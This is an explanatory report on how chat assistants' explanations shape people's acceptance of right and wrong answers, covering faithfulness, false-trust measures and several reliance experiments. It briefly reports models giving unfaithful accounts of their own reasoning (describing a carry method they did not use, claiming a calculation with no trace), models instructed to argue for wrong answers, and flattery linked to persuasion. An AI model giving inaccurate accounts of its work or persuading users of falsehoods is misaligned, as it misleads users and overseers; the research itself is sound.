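# When a chat assistant's explanation takes the place of checking its answer

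## What it means to check an assistant's answer

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The assistant usually adds an explanation to its answer, giving supporting details or the steps that lead from the question to the result. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study how these explanations affect readers, and in particular whether a fluent explanation leads them to accept a wrong answer. A reader may follow the steps, find nothing to object to, and mistakenly believe they have checked the answer.

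Suppose a user asks an assistant on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half the size it reached on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, one doubling earlier. The assistant answers day 5, explaining that the starter grows steadily over the ten days, so half of the growth takes half of the time. The steps come in order and half of ten is five, but a starter that doubles daily does not grow steadily. On day 5 it still had five doublings to go and was one thirty-second of its final size, about 3%.

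Someone who only reads the steps asks whether each seems to follow from the one before. In a grounded check, the person tests the answer against something other than the assistant's claims, such as a source, a calculation, a program run or a proof checker. Here a calculation is enough. If the size on day 5 is one unit, doubling it five times gives 32 units, but the assistant's answer requires 2.

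The puzzle is one of 30 questions that people discussed with a language model in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. When the assigned answer was day 5, the model gave it up in 54% of conversations. Most wrong answers are easier to defend than this one, which produced almost half of all such reversals, while eleven of the 30 questions produced none.

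*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) shows the gap between reading and checking on a larger scale. Students judged several assistants' answers to questions about digital logic circuits. No assistant matched the official solution on seven of the questions, yet students marked a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgements. The paper attributes this to how plausible the explanations were. The figure alone cannot establish that, since a student who can't solve the circuit might accept an answer without an explanation just as readily.

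### Plausible, correct, faithful

People who call an explanation good may mean that it convinces them, that it is true, or that it shows how the model got its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation is correct if its statements are true and support the conclusion.

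The clearest cases come from research that looks inside a model. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced part of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it answered with the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible and correct, and a pupil could use it to get 95, but it is not faithful. For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the written steps matched an intermediate step that the researchers could find inside the model, so the explanation had all three properties. Asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation of which they found no evidence at all. (Their method captures only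 a fraction of what the model computes, so a missing trace is weaker evidence than a trace they found.)

Plausibility, faithfulness and correctness can also combine in other ways. If a model did reach "day 5" by halving ten, the sourdough explanation is plausible and faithful but wrong. A complete printout of the numbers a network computed to reach a wrong answer would be faithful but neither plausible nor correct. A correct explanation can also fail to convince. In one conversation that Jones and colleagues reproduce, a participant kept a wrong answer after the model had correctly explained the right one.

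An answer can also be right when its explanation contains an error. One question in the same experiments was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. When arguing for the right answer, the model repeatedly said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on a 57 mm ball, but the true figure is about 0.04 mm. A reader who noticed this error and rejected the answer because of it would be mistaken.

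Plausibility is the only one of the three properties that a reader can judge from the text alone. Judging correctness takes knowledge of the subject or a grounded check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that their results vary with the task and the model.

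Even a perfect measure of faithfulness might do little to help someone tell whether an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared unfaithfulness scores for right and wrong answers and found no consistently clear association across datasets and models. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with an invented system that highlights words to explain its decisions. It highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the system works, but people would still do better with them because they look worse whenever the output is wrong.

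*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every factor that caused the output, describes how those factors relate, and meets standards of good reasoning such as logical correctness. Under that definition, an illogical explanation cannot be faithful. Separating faithfulness from sound reasoning is better for catching errors, because a reader could find a bad step if the explanation recorded it faithfully.

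### Counting what people accept

Reliance means adopting the assistant's answer as one's own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude, because someone may trust a system and still not use it, for instance for lack of time. Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

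*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) describes a known difficulty with this last definition, drawn from earlier work. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the system is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person would be sensible to defer to the system, but if the system is wrong on that occasion, the definition classes the choice as overreliance. The alternative is to judge whether deferring was the better policy, regardless of the outcome. Most experiments still grade by outcome. The researchers know the right answers and want to find out whether people can tell when the more reliable option is wrong.

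Discrimination measures how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, and so, on average, does someone who flips a coin. Jones and colleagues estimated a closely related quantity from the conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant. They found that people could tell the difference to some degree on matters they already felt sure about. The model won more often when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood, by about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own first answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

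False trust looks at the same judgements from the other end. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define it as the share of wrong answers among those that the user judged correct. It depends on the user and also on how often the assistant is right. Take a user who accepts 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and give that user 100 answers from each of two assistants:

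| | Assistant right 50 times in 100 | Assistant right 90 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 40 of 50 | 72 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35 of 50 | 7 of 10 |
| All answers accepted | 75 | 79 |
| False trust | 35/75 = 47% | 7/79 = 9% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 10 points |

In general, if the assistant is right with probability *p* and the user accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, then

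false trust = (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

A user who accepted every answer would have a false trust of 1 − *p*, which is 50% with the first assistant and 10% with the second. The judgement of the user in the table lowers these figures by about three points and one point. Nearly all of the fall from 47% to 9% therefore comes from the second assistant being right more often. The user still accepts seven in ten wrong answers, so the better assistant lowers false trust without making the user better at catching errors.

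Caution can also lower false trust. A user who accepts 30% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has the same 10 points of discrimination, but with the first assistant this user's false trust is 20%/50%, or 40%. The user also rejects 70% of the right answers. Palod and colleagues remark that a user who rejected everything would have the lowest false trust, though their formula gives no defined value when nothing is accepted. On those seven questions, every answer the circuit students accepted was wrong, so their false trust was 100% however carefully they read. An experiment therefore needs to report the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues fixed their assistant's accuracy at 50%, because false trust is rare with a nearly perfect assistant, whatever its explanations are like.

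Calibration, the last of these measures, is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When someone is well calibrated, 70% of the answers they hold with 70% confidence are right. The term applies to models as well as users. Someone can have good calibration without good discrimination. For example, a user who feels 90% sure of every answer from an assistant that is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out a single error. Lee and See make a similar distinction for trust. In their terms, a person's trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and has resolution when it also rises and falls with the system's capability.

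### Why assistants explain, and why explanations persuade

Developers train chat assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer a full answer with reasons to a bare result. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that this training and the demand for user-friendly products favour explanations that sound like human reasoning, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. They do not measure this effect, but this report later covers experiments on training for human approval. Models also do better on mathematics and common-sense questions when they write out intermediate steps, so some of the text that reads as an explanation is there because it improves the answer.

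People tend to treat the ease of taking something in, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign of truth. Passi and colleagues, who reviewed about 50 papers, write that users often take the fluency, length and speed of an assistant's output as signs of its accuracy, because properly evaluating so much text takes effort. These are poor signs, because a chat assistant is fluent and fast whether it is right or wrong.

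A second effect is the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and that they lower their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work. A person who has just read an assistant's explanation has not tried to write it out, and seems likely to be overconfident in the same way, though this is an extrapolation from household devices.

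Reasons can persuade even when they are empty. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 93% agreed when the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when the person gave a real reason, being in a rush. With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether or not the person gave the empty reason, and 42% agreed when the person gave the real one. People seem to have considered what the reason was when the request was larger.

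In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question for each of 420 undergraduates was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant supported a wrong answer. Among students who only saw a line stating the supposedly correct answer, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who discussed the question with the assistant. This large difference cannot all be attributed to the assistant's reasons. Conversation also left room for flattery, which was associated with successful persuasion in these experiments, and the instructions introduced the bare line as a hint from an "experimental" assistant, which may have put students off.

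The same experiment tested the effect of a grounded check by showing half of the students the right answer after every question. Among these students, 67% accepted the assistant's wrong answer to the final question after a conversation if it had been right on all four earlier questions, compared with 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Among students who never saw the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference well within chance, so there was no clear sign that they had learned to distrust an assistant that was wrong every time. The researchers did not pay students for accuracy and had told the model which side to argue, so the percentages may not carry over to everyday use, where errors are accidental and stakes differ.

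### From autopilots to text classifiers

Researchers studied these questions before chat assistants existed, and a 2004 review by Lee and See drew together work on people who supervise machines in aircraft, ships and factories. Pilots let an autopilot fly an Airbus A320 into the ground. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Engineers already had names for these failures. Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is refusing its help when one should accept it. Lee and See argued that trust guides how much operators rely on a system that is too complex for them to understand completely. People base that trust, they wrote, on how well the system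 has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A chat assistant's explanation looks like information about how the system works, so an unfaithful explanation offers people a false basis for trust.

By the late 2010s, several studies had found that people made better decisions when artificial intelligence (AI) systems explained their recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together in each of the earlier studies they tabulated. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would therefore have raised their scores. They ran a fairer test with 1,626 participants and AI classifiers about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission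 Test (LSAT). Some worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. On the beer reviews, the AI scored 84% and people alone scored 82%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve scores over the recommendation and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

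That flat average hid two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and, for beer reviews and LSAT questions, lowered it when the AI was wrong. Earlier psychology research had found that people also tend to accept one another's explanations even when they are wrong. Because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, a gain of one point on those makes up for a loss of about five points on the other eight. On book reviews, explaining the recommendation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, so the abstract's claim that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation regardless of its correctness is broader than the results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews for themselves. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right.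 The explanations were also unlike a chat assistant's. For the reviews, they were highlighted words. For the LSAT questions, the researchers found no automatic method that gave reasonable results, so one of them wrote arguments of a sentence or two for every option, including the wrong ones.

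## Factual questions answered with explanations, sources or neither

By 2024, a chat assistant could write a fluent paragraph for either side of a yes-or-no question, so researchers no longer had to write arguments for wrong answers themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this ability to measure how much such a paragraph adds to a bare answer, and how its effect compares with that of clickable links to sources. They first watched a small group use ChatGPT, then ran a large experiment on the response features that seemed to matter to that group.

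### Sixteen people with ChatGPT

In June 2024, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT during a video call while thinking aloud. One question was about a general fact (has Paris hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo?), one came from health or law, and one was a maths problem. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT offered, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

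ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in 9. It gave no answer in the remaining case. People who agreed with a wrong answer were about as sure of themselves as people who agreed with a right one, averaging 6.15 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale.

Participants then repeated the three tasks with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, such as "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong. Try again." They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. In two of the other three, ChatGPT itself got the answer right the second time. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. With so few people, this is only a hint that talking longer with the assistant made them more confident without making them much more accurate.

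Participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times across both rounds, and in 7 of these cases they had checked sources. One of them first accepted its answer to a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. Another participant noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself, dating Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, and asked three more rounds of questions until the right answer emerged. In 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, however, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

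Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the response came in steps, others because it cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea outright. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that nobody can judge a response's faithfulness by reading it, the nine had no good grounds for their view.

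### Writing a case for both answers

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 adults in the United States through an online platform in August 2024. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions and saw a response to each one from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared all the responses in advance, and warned participants in the instructions that the responses might be inaccurate even when they sounded convincing.

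The researchers wrote 32 questions from two National Geographic Kids books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people who had no help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly, so most people start out leaning towards the wrong answer. One is whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans (they do not), and another is whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the trench).

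The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Each paragraph it wrote gave the answer and then supported it. For the versions without an explanation, the researchers kept the answer and cut the support. They got the sources by giving the same prompts to Perplexity AI, a search engine built on a language model, and attaching three randomly chosen links from those it returned. The links were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate even when they were attached to a wrong answer, so someone who opened them had a fair chance of finding out that Theta was wrong.

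An answer could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. Every participant saw one response of each of the eight kinds, so Theta was right half the time. Participants never learned whether they or Theta had been right. They could open Theta's links, but the researchers again asked them not to search for themselves. The team had registered the design and the main analyses before collecting data.

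The answer key includes at least one doubtful claim, that our eyes have more than a million moving parts. ChatGPT's explanation for this answer relies on the number of light-sensitive cells in the retina, but includes the caveat that "each individual component may not be a moving part per se". Its explanation for the opposite answer, that the eye has far fewer parts that move independently, is arguably better. A participant who weighed the argument carefully could have chosen the answer the experiment marked as wrong.

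### What the explanation added

The table gives the share of participants whose final answer agreed with Theta's, along with their discrimination between right and wrong answers.

| Theta's answer | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

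An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points. It raised agreement with wrong answers by less than five, because agreement was already 78% without an explanation. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, as Si and colleagues had found in a smaller fact-checking study. The evidence is weak for wrong answers without sources. With 308 answers in each cell, chance alone would produce a rise as large as the one observed about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger when Theta also gave sources, because the explanation then raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Averaged over wrong answers with and without sources, the rise is 6.7 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

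The negative figures for discrimination mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, because the wrong answers were the ones people already found plausible. That choice also makes agreement a poor measure of reliance here. Participants did not answer the questions themselves before seeing Theta's answers, so someone who already believed that the Moon has had more visitors than the trench counts as relying on Theta when they agree with it.

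A simple model separates the two. Suppose that a participant defers to Theta with probability *d*, and otherwise ignores it and answers alone, with probability *q* of being right. Then

agreement with right answers = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

agreement with wrong answers = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*).

The two rates add up to 1 + *d*. For bare answers, this gives *d* = 0.672 + 0.782 − 1, or about 0.45, and *q* = 0.40, which fits questions that fewer than half of people get right. On this estimate, people deferring to Theta account for only 45 of the 78 points of agreement with bare wrong answers, and people who would have been wrong anyway account for the other 33. With an explanation, *d* rises to 0.61, so about one more person in six defers. This effect is larger than 4.6 points would suggest, because most of the people who newly defer to a wrong answer would have given it without Theta's help.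 The model is crude, since people can also weigh Theta's answer against their own opinion, but it shows how an explanation can increase deference sizeably while barely changing agreement with wrong answers.

Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation brought agreement with wrong answers almost back to where it had been with no sources.

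The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. Participants did best with sources alone when Theta was wrong, and with both explanations and sources when it was right. Based on the table, the two formats would work equally well for an assistant that is right 57% of the time. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did here, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%, which shows how hard these questions were for people to judge.

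### The questions people stopped asking

After each answer, participants could write a follow-up question for Theta or tick a box to say they were satisfied. When Theta gave only a bare answer, 71.4% wrote a question if it was right and 65.3% if it was wrong. With an explanation, these shares fell to 28.2% and 27.6%, a drop nearly as large for wrong answers as for right ones. This is the experiment's most direct sign that an explanation can take the place of checking. Explanations also raised participants' confidence on the seven-point scale, by 0.7 points for right answers and just over half a point for wrong ones.

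The content of the questions weakens this evidence somewhat. The researchers sorted a sample of 200 into groups that could overlap. They found that 61% asked about related matters, such as the best time of year to dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, 28.5% asked for sources or an explanation, and only 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement. Part of the fall in questions therefore occurred because Theta had already given an explanation to people who would have asked for one. A follow-up question is also not a grounded check, because the reply would again have been only the assistant's word. The measure is closer to satisfaction than to checking, and people were equally satisfied with explanations for true and false answers.

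When answers came with both an explanation and sources, however, participants wrote a follow-up question for 12.7% of right answers and 25.6% of wrong ones, so the links seem to have alerted some of them to a problem. One participant asked why a source contradicted Theta's statement.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. In another, it wrote that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In the third, it called the platypus the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, but also mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

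Participants agreed with 69.7% of these self-contradicting answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Some had clearly done the arithmetic, including one who wrote to Theta, "213 isn't two thirds of 430". But the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random. They appeared in the answers to three particular questions, and participants may have known more about Brazil or egg-laying mammals than about the other topics.

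Kim and colleagues also write that people relied less on self-contradicting explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. Their figures hardly support this. Agreement averaged 73.2% for unexplained wrong answers and 69.7% for answers that their own explanations refuted, and the second figure is based on only 155 answers.

A later experiment dealt with the problem of random assignment. In August 2025, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, gave the same questions to 604 people who used chat assistants at most twice a week. They prepared four explanations for each question, arguing for the right or the wrong answer, with or without a contradiction, and assigned them at random. None came with sources. (The study was mainly about short videos that presented language models as machines, tools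 or companions. The videos made no clear difference to overall agreement, though people who had watched the one about machines were especially wary of contradictions.)

Contradictions lowered agreement from 85% to 62%, raised the share of people who wrote a follow-up question from 22% to 43%, and increased the average time spent on a question from 57 to 77 seconds. People evidently noticed the contradictions, but their accuracy stayed at 45% because they gave up right answers as well as wrong ones. They again agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, 80% against 71%, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

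In the first experiment, only wrong answers came with contradictions, so a reader who spotted one could be sure the answer was wrong. In the second, right and wrong answers had them equally often, so spotting one didn't help the reader judge the answer. Everyday use is presumably somewhere in between. How much a reader gains from looking for contradictions depends on how much more often an assistant contradicts itself when it is wrong, which can't be determined from 24 explanations written to order.

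The Brazil question also shows that an explanation may be free of contradictions only because it gives the reader less to check. In the consistent explanation Chen and colleagues used for the wrong answer, Brazil has more than 210 million people and its neighbours have far fewer, but the continent's total population is missing. Without that figure, a reader cannot do the sum that exposes the error.

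### Who opened the sources

Of the 308 participants in the first experiment, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one in all four questions that offered sources. Those who clicked spent about twice as long on the question and were more often right. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to click, so these gaps may be partly because those who clicked were more careful or already had doubts. When Theta was wrong, 63% of those who clicked still gave its answer, although the source pages tended to be accurate.

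People clicked on sources a little less often when there was also an explanation, 22.1% against 27.9% for wrong answers and 25.0% against 28.2% for right ones. The difference was not statistically significant, though it is in the direction one would expect if reading replaces checking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report a similar pattern from a fact-checking task with 208 people. Participants could open the evidence on the same page, and they overwhelmingly named it as the most useful information. They used it less often when the system also gave a written explanation, but turned to it when that explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

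Participants clicked so few links that it is unclear how sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than their contents. That could explain the higher agreement with right answers, but a credible site should also make a wrong answer more convincing. Some of the benefit reached people who opened no links. They were right on 24.2% of the questions Theta got wrong, compared with 19.5% when Theta gave no sources. Reading the web addresses may have helped them. For example, one address listed under the claim that our eyes do not have a million moving parts contained the words "over 2 million working parts".

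Links can also raise trust when they don't support the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more trust in a chatbot's answers when these came with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they checked the citations. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no sign that participants noticed invalid links, although they spent more time on responses with references. The benefit that Kim and colleagues measured therefore depends on the quality of their links. Similarly, in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), false claims about the data seemed less accurate with citations to the steps of an analysis than with program code or no explanation.

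People rarely click on references in real products either. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The rates at which the students clicked on references and hovered over them were both below 25% for every system. The group was very small, but being asked to judge accuracy should have encouraged them to check.

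### When people are free to search

Theta's readers saw one fixed response per question, got no reply to their follow-up questions and were not supposed to look anything up. The responses also came from 2024 models, and current assistants get many more such questions right. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) looked for questions that earlier models had failed, but current models could answer most of them. The researchers therefore wrote five of their six questions themselves, on points where online sources conflict.

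In one study, 199 participants saw a chatbot's answers with links, next to a button that opened a web search. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of those pages, so clicks on an assistant's links can badly understate how much people check. Whether someone checked depended far more on the person than on the question, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less. These rates may not hold in ordinary use, because the button may have prompted some of the searching and most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the extension.

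People still relied too much on the chatbot, and those who visited more websites were no more accurate. This is weak evidence about web search in general, because Yazan and colleagues chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. People who consulted more AI tools did score higher, and the researchers suggest checking with a second AI tool. But the same people did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. The higher scores may therefore be due to the kind of person who seeks a second opinion rather than to the checking itself.

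## Film questions where the advice was wrong

Kim and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two answers, so the 78% who agreed with Theta's bare wrong answers may have included people who would have said they didn't know if they could. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave all participants that option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five online experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films. Some participants could get an answer from an AI tool and others could not.

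The questions covered details such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers picked details that few people would have written about online, so that a language model trained mostly on online text would tend to make something up. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. In Study 1a, people put the questions to it live, but about one request in ten failed. From Study 1b onwards, the researchers showed people one of three recorded answers to each question, chosen at random. The recorded answers for the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The right answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

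The recorded answers were only a sentence or two long and made no real argument, but many contained invented detail. The answer about the crocodile added that it tied in with the film's Egyptian setting, which is close to a reason. The experiments therefore only approximately measure the effect of an answer without an explanation.

### How many people still declined

In Study 1a, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI tool and 6% with it. In Study 1b, the figures were 44% and 3%. In Study 4, the advice appeared next to each question without participants having to seek it, and the rate still fell from 35% to 1%.

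The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five. The questions never changed, but without the tool people declined anywhere from 17% to 44% of them, so the willingness to say "I don't know" depends a good deal on the set-up. The 17% figure comes from Study 2, which also asked people to rate their confidence after every question. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that this encouraged guessing. They counted blank responses and random typing as declining. Studies 1a and 1b paid participants a flat 30 pence whatever they wrote, so some who left a box empty may just have been saving effort. With the tool, they could save nearly as much by copying its answer.

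Study 2 gives the most complete results because it measured confidence and offered half of the participants money for right answers. The shares below are of all questions asked, and the share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| | No AI tool, unpaid | AI tool, unpaid | No AI tool, paid | AI tool, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
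| Wrong | 55% | 89% | 46% | 81% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Unpaid participants gave about 34 more wrong answers per 100 questions with the tool than without it. They gave 18 fewer right answers and said "I don't know" 16 fewer times.

Without the tool, unpaid participants were well calibrated on average: their confidence averaged about 30, and they got 28% of questions right. With it, their confidence was 66 points higher than their accuracy. Average confidence without the tool may be low partly because people also rated the questions they declined to answer. But even if all of those ratings had been zero, the average for the questions they answered would be only about 36.

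Press coverage made the results look tidier than they are by combining figures from different groups of people. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports together that declining to answer fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30 to 76. The figures for declining are from Study 1b, the accuracy figures combine the unpaid participants of Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures are from Study 2, where declining fell from 17% to 1%.

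### Where the right answers went

Marcoccia and colleagues infer from the drop in accuracy that people gave up answers they knew, or could have reached, for a confident but wrong suggestion. But some of the lost right answers were probably vague guesses that the advice made more specific. The scoring key accepts "a car" for Monica's vehicle (a 2008 blue Toyota Aygo), "red" or "white" for the football kit, and green, brown or blue for the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, so a person who had never seen any of these films could score by guessing. Someone who would have got the point for "a car" would lose it by writing "a Fiat 500", as one of the recorded answers suggested.

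The key also shows how closely people followed the advice. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a white kit with dark blue trim, were acceptable. A participant who copied every answer would have scored about 11% on average, or about 6% if the scorers rejected the kit for its blue trim. Unpaid participants with the tool scored between 7% and 11% in Studies 2 to 4, about as expected if nearly all of them had copied nearly every answer.

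### Paying for right answers

In Studies 2 to 4, paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong.

Payment made people use the tool a little less. In Study 2, paid participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions and unpaid participants on 5.4. In Study 3, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Among people with the tool, payment also raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. Without the tool, payment improved accuracy only in Study 2.

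The researchers suggest that people did better because they relied on the tool less. Skipping the advice can explain only a small part of the gain. In Study 2, paid participants skipped it on about 8% more of the questions. If they had done as well on those questions as people without the tool, their accuracy would have risen by about two points, but it rose by seven. Most of the improvement must have come from people who saw the advice and rejected it. In Study 4, nobody could avoid seeing the advice, and accuracy still doubled. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked the answers up, so it is unclear how participants knew the advice was wrong.

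Even when participants were paid, those with the tool declined far fewer questions than those without it. The rates were 2% against 21% in Study 2, 8% against 41% in Study 3 and 7% against 39% in Study 4. Under the payment rule, declining every question would have cost nothing, but the average paid participant with the tool in Study 2 would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for those without it.

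Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that payment would make people decline more often but that the tool would weaken this effect. They did not find this in any of the three studies. In Study 3, payment raised declining by 9 percentage points without the tool and by 6 with it, a difference well within chance. They conclude that payment and the tool acted largely independently, but this conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. In relative terms, declining rose by just over a quarter without the tool, from 32% to 41%, and more than quadrupled with it, from 1.7% to 7.8%. By that measure, the tool did not weaken the effect of payment in Study 3.

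### Whether people were wrong to follow it

The researchers made the advice wrong on purpose. If an assistant is usually right, following it is sensible, and a person who stops saying "I don't know" after consulting it might know more than before. Because their assistant was nearly always wrong, the researchers argue that sensible reliance on a reliable tool cannot explain why people said "I don't know" less often.

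The trouble with this argument is that the participants couldn't know how unreliable the tool was, because they never learned its name or whether its answers were right. Whether deferring makes sense depends on how reliable people can expect an assistant to be, and they presumably based their expectations on the assistants they already used. If they thought the tool was more likely to be right than wrong, answering was sensible even for those who stood to lose money, so the losses don't show that deferring was unreasonable.

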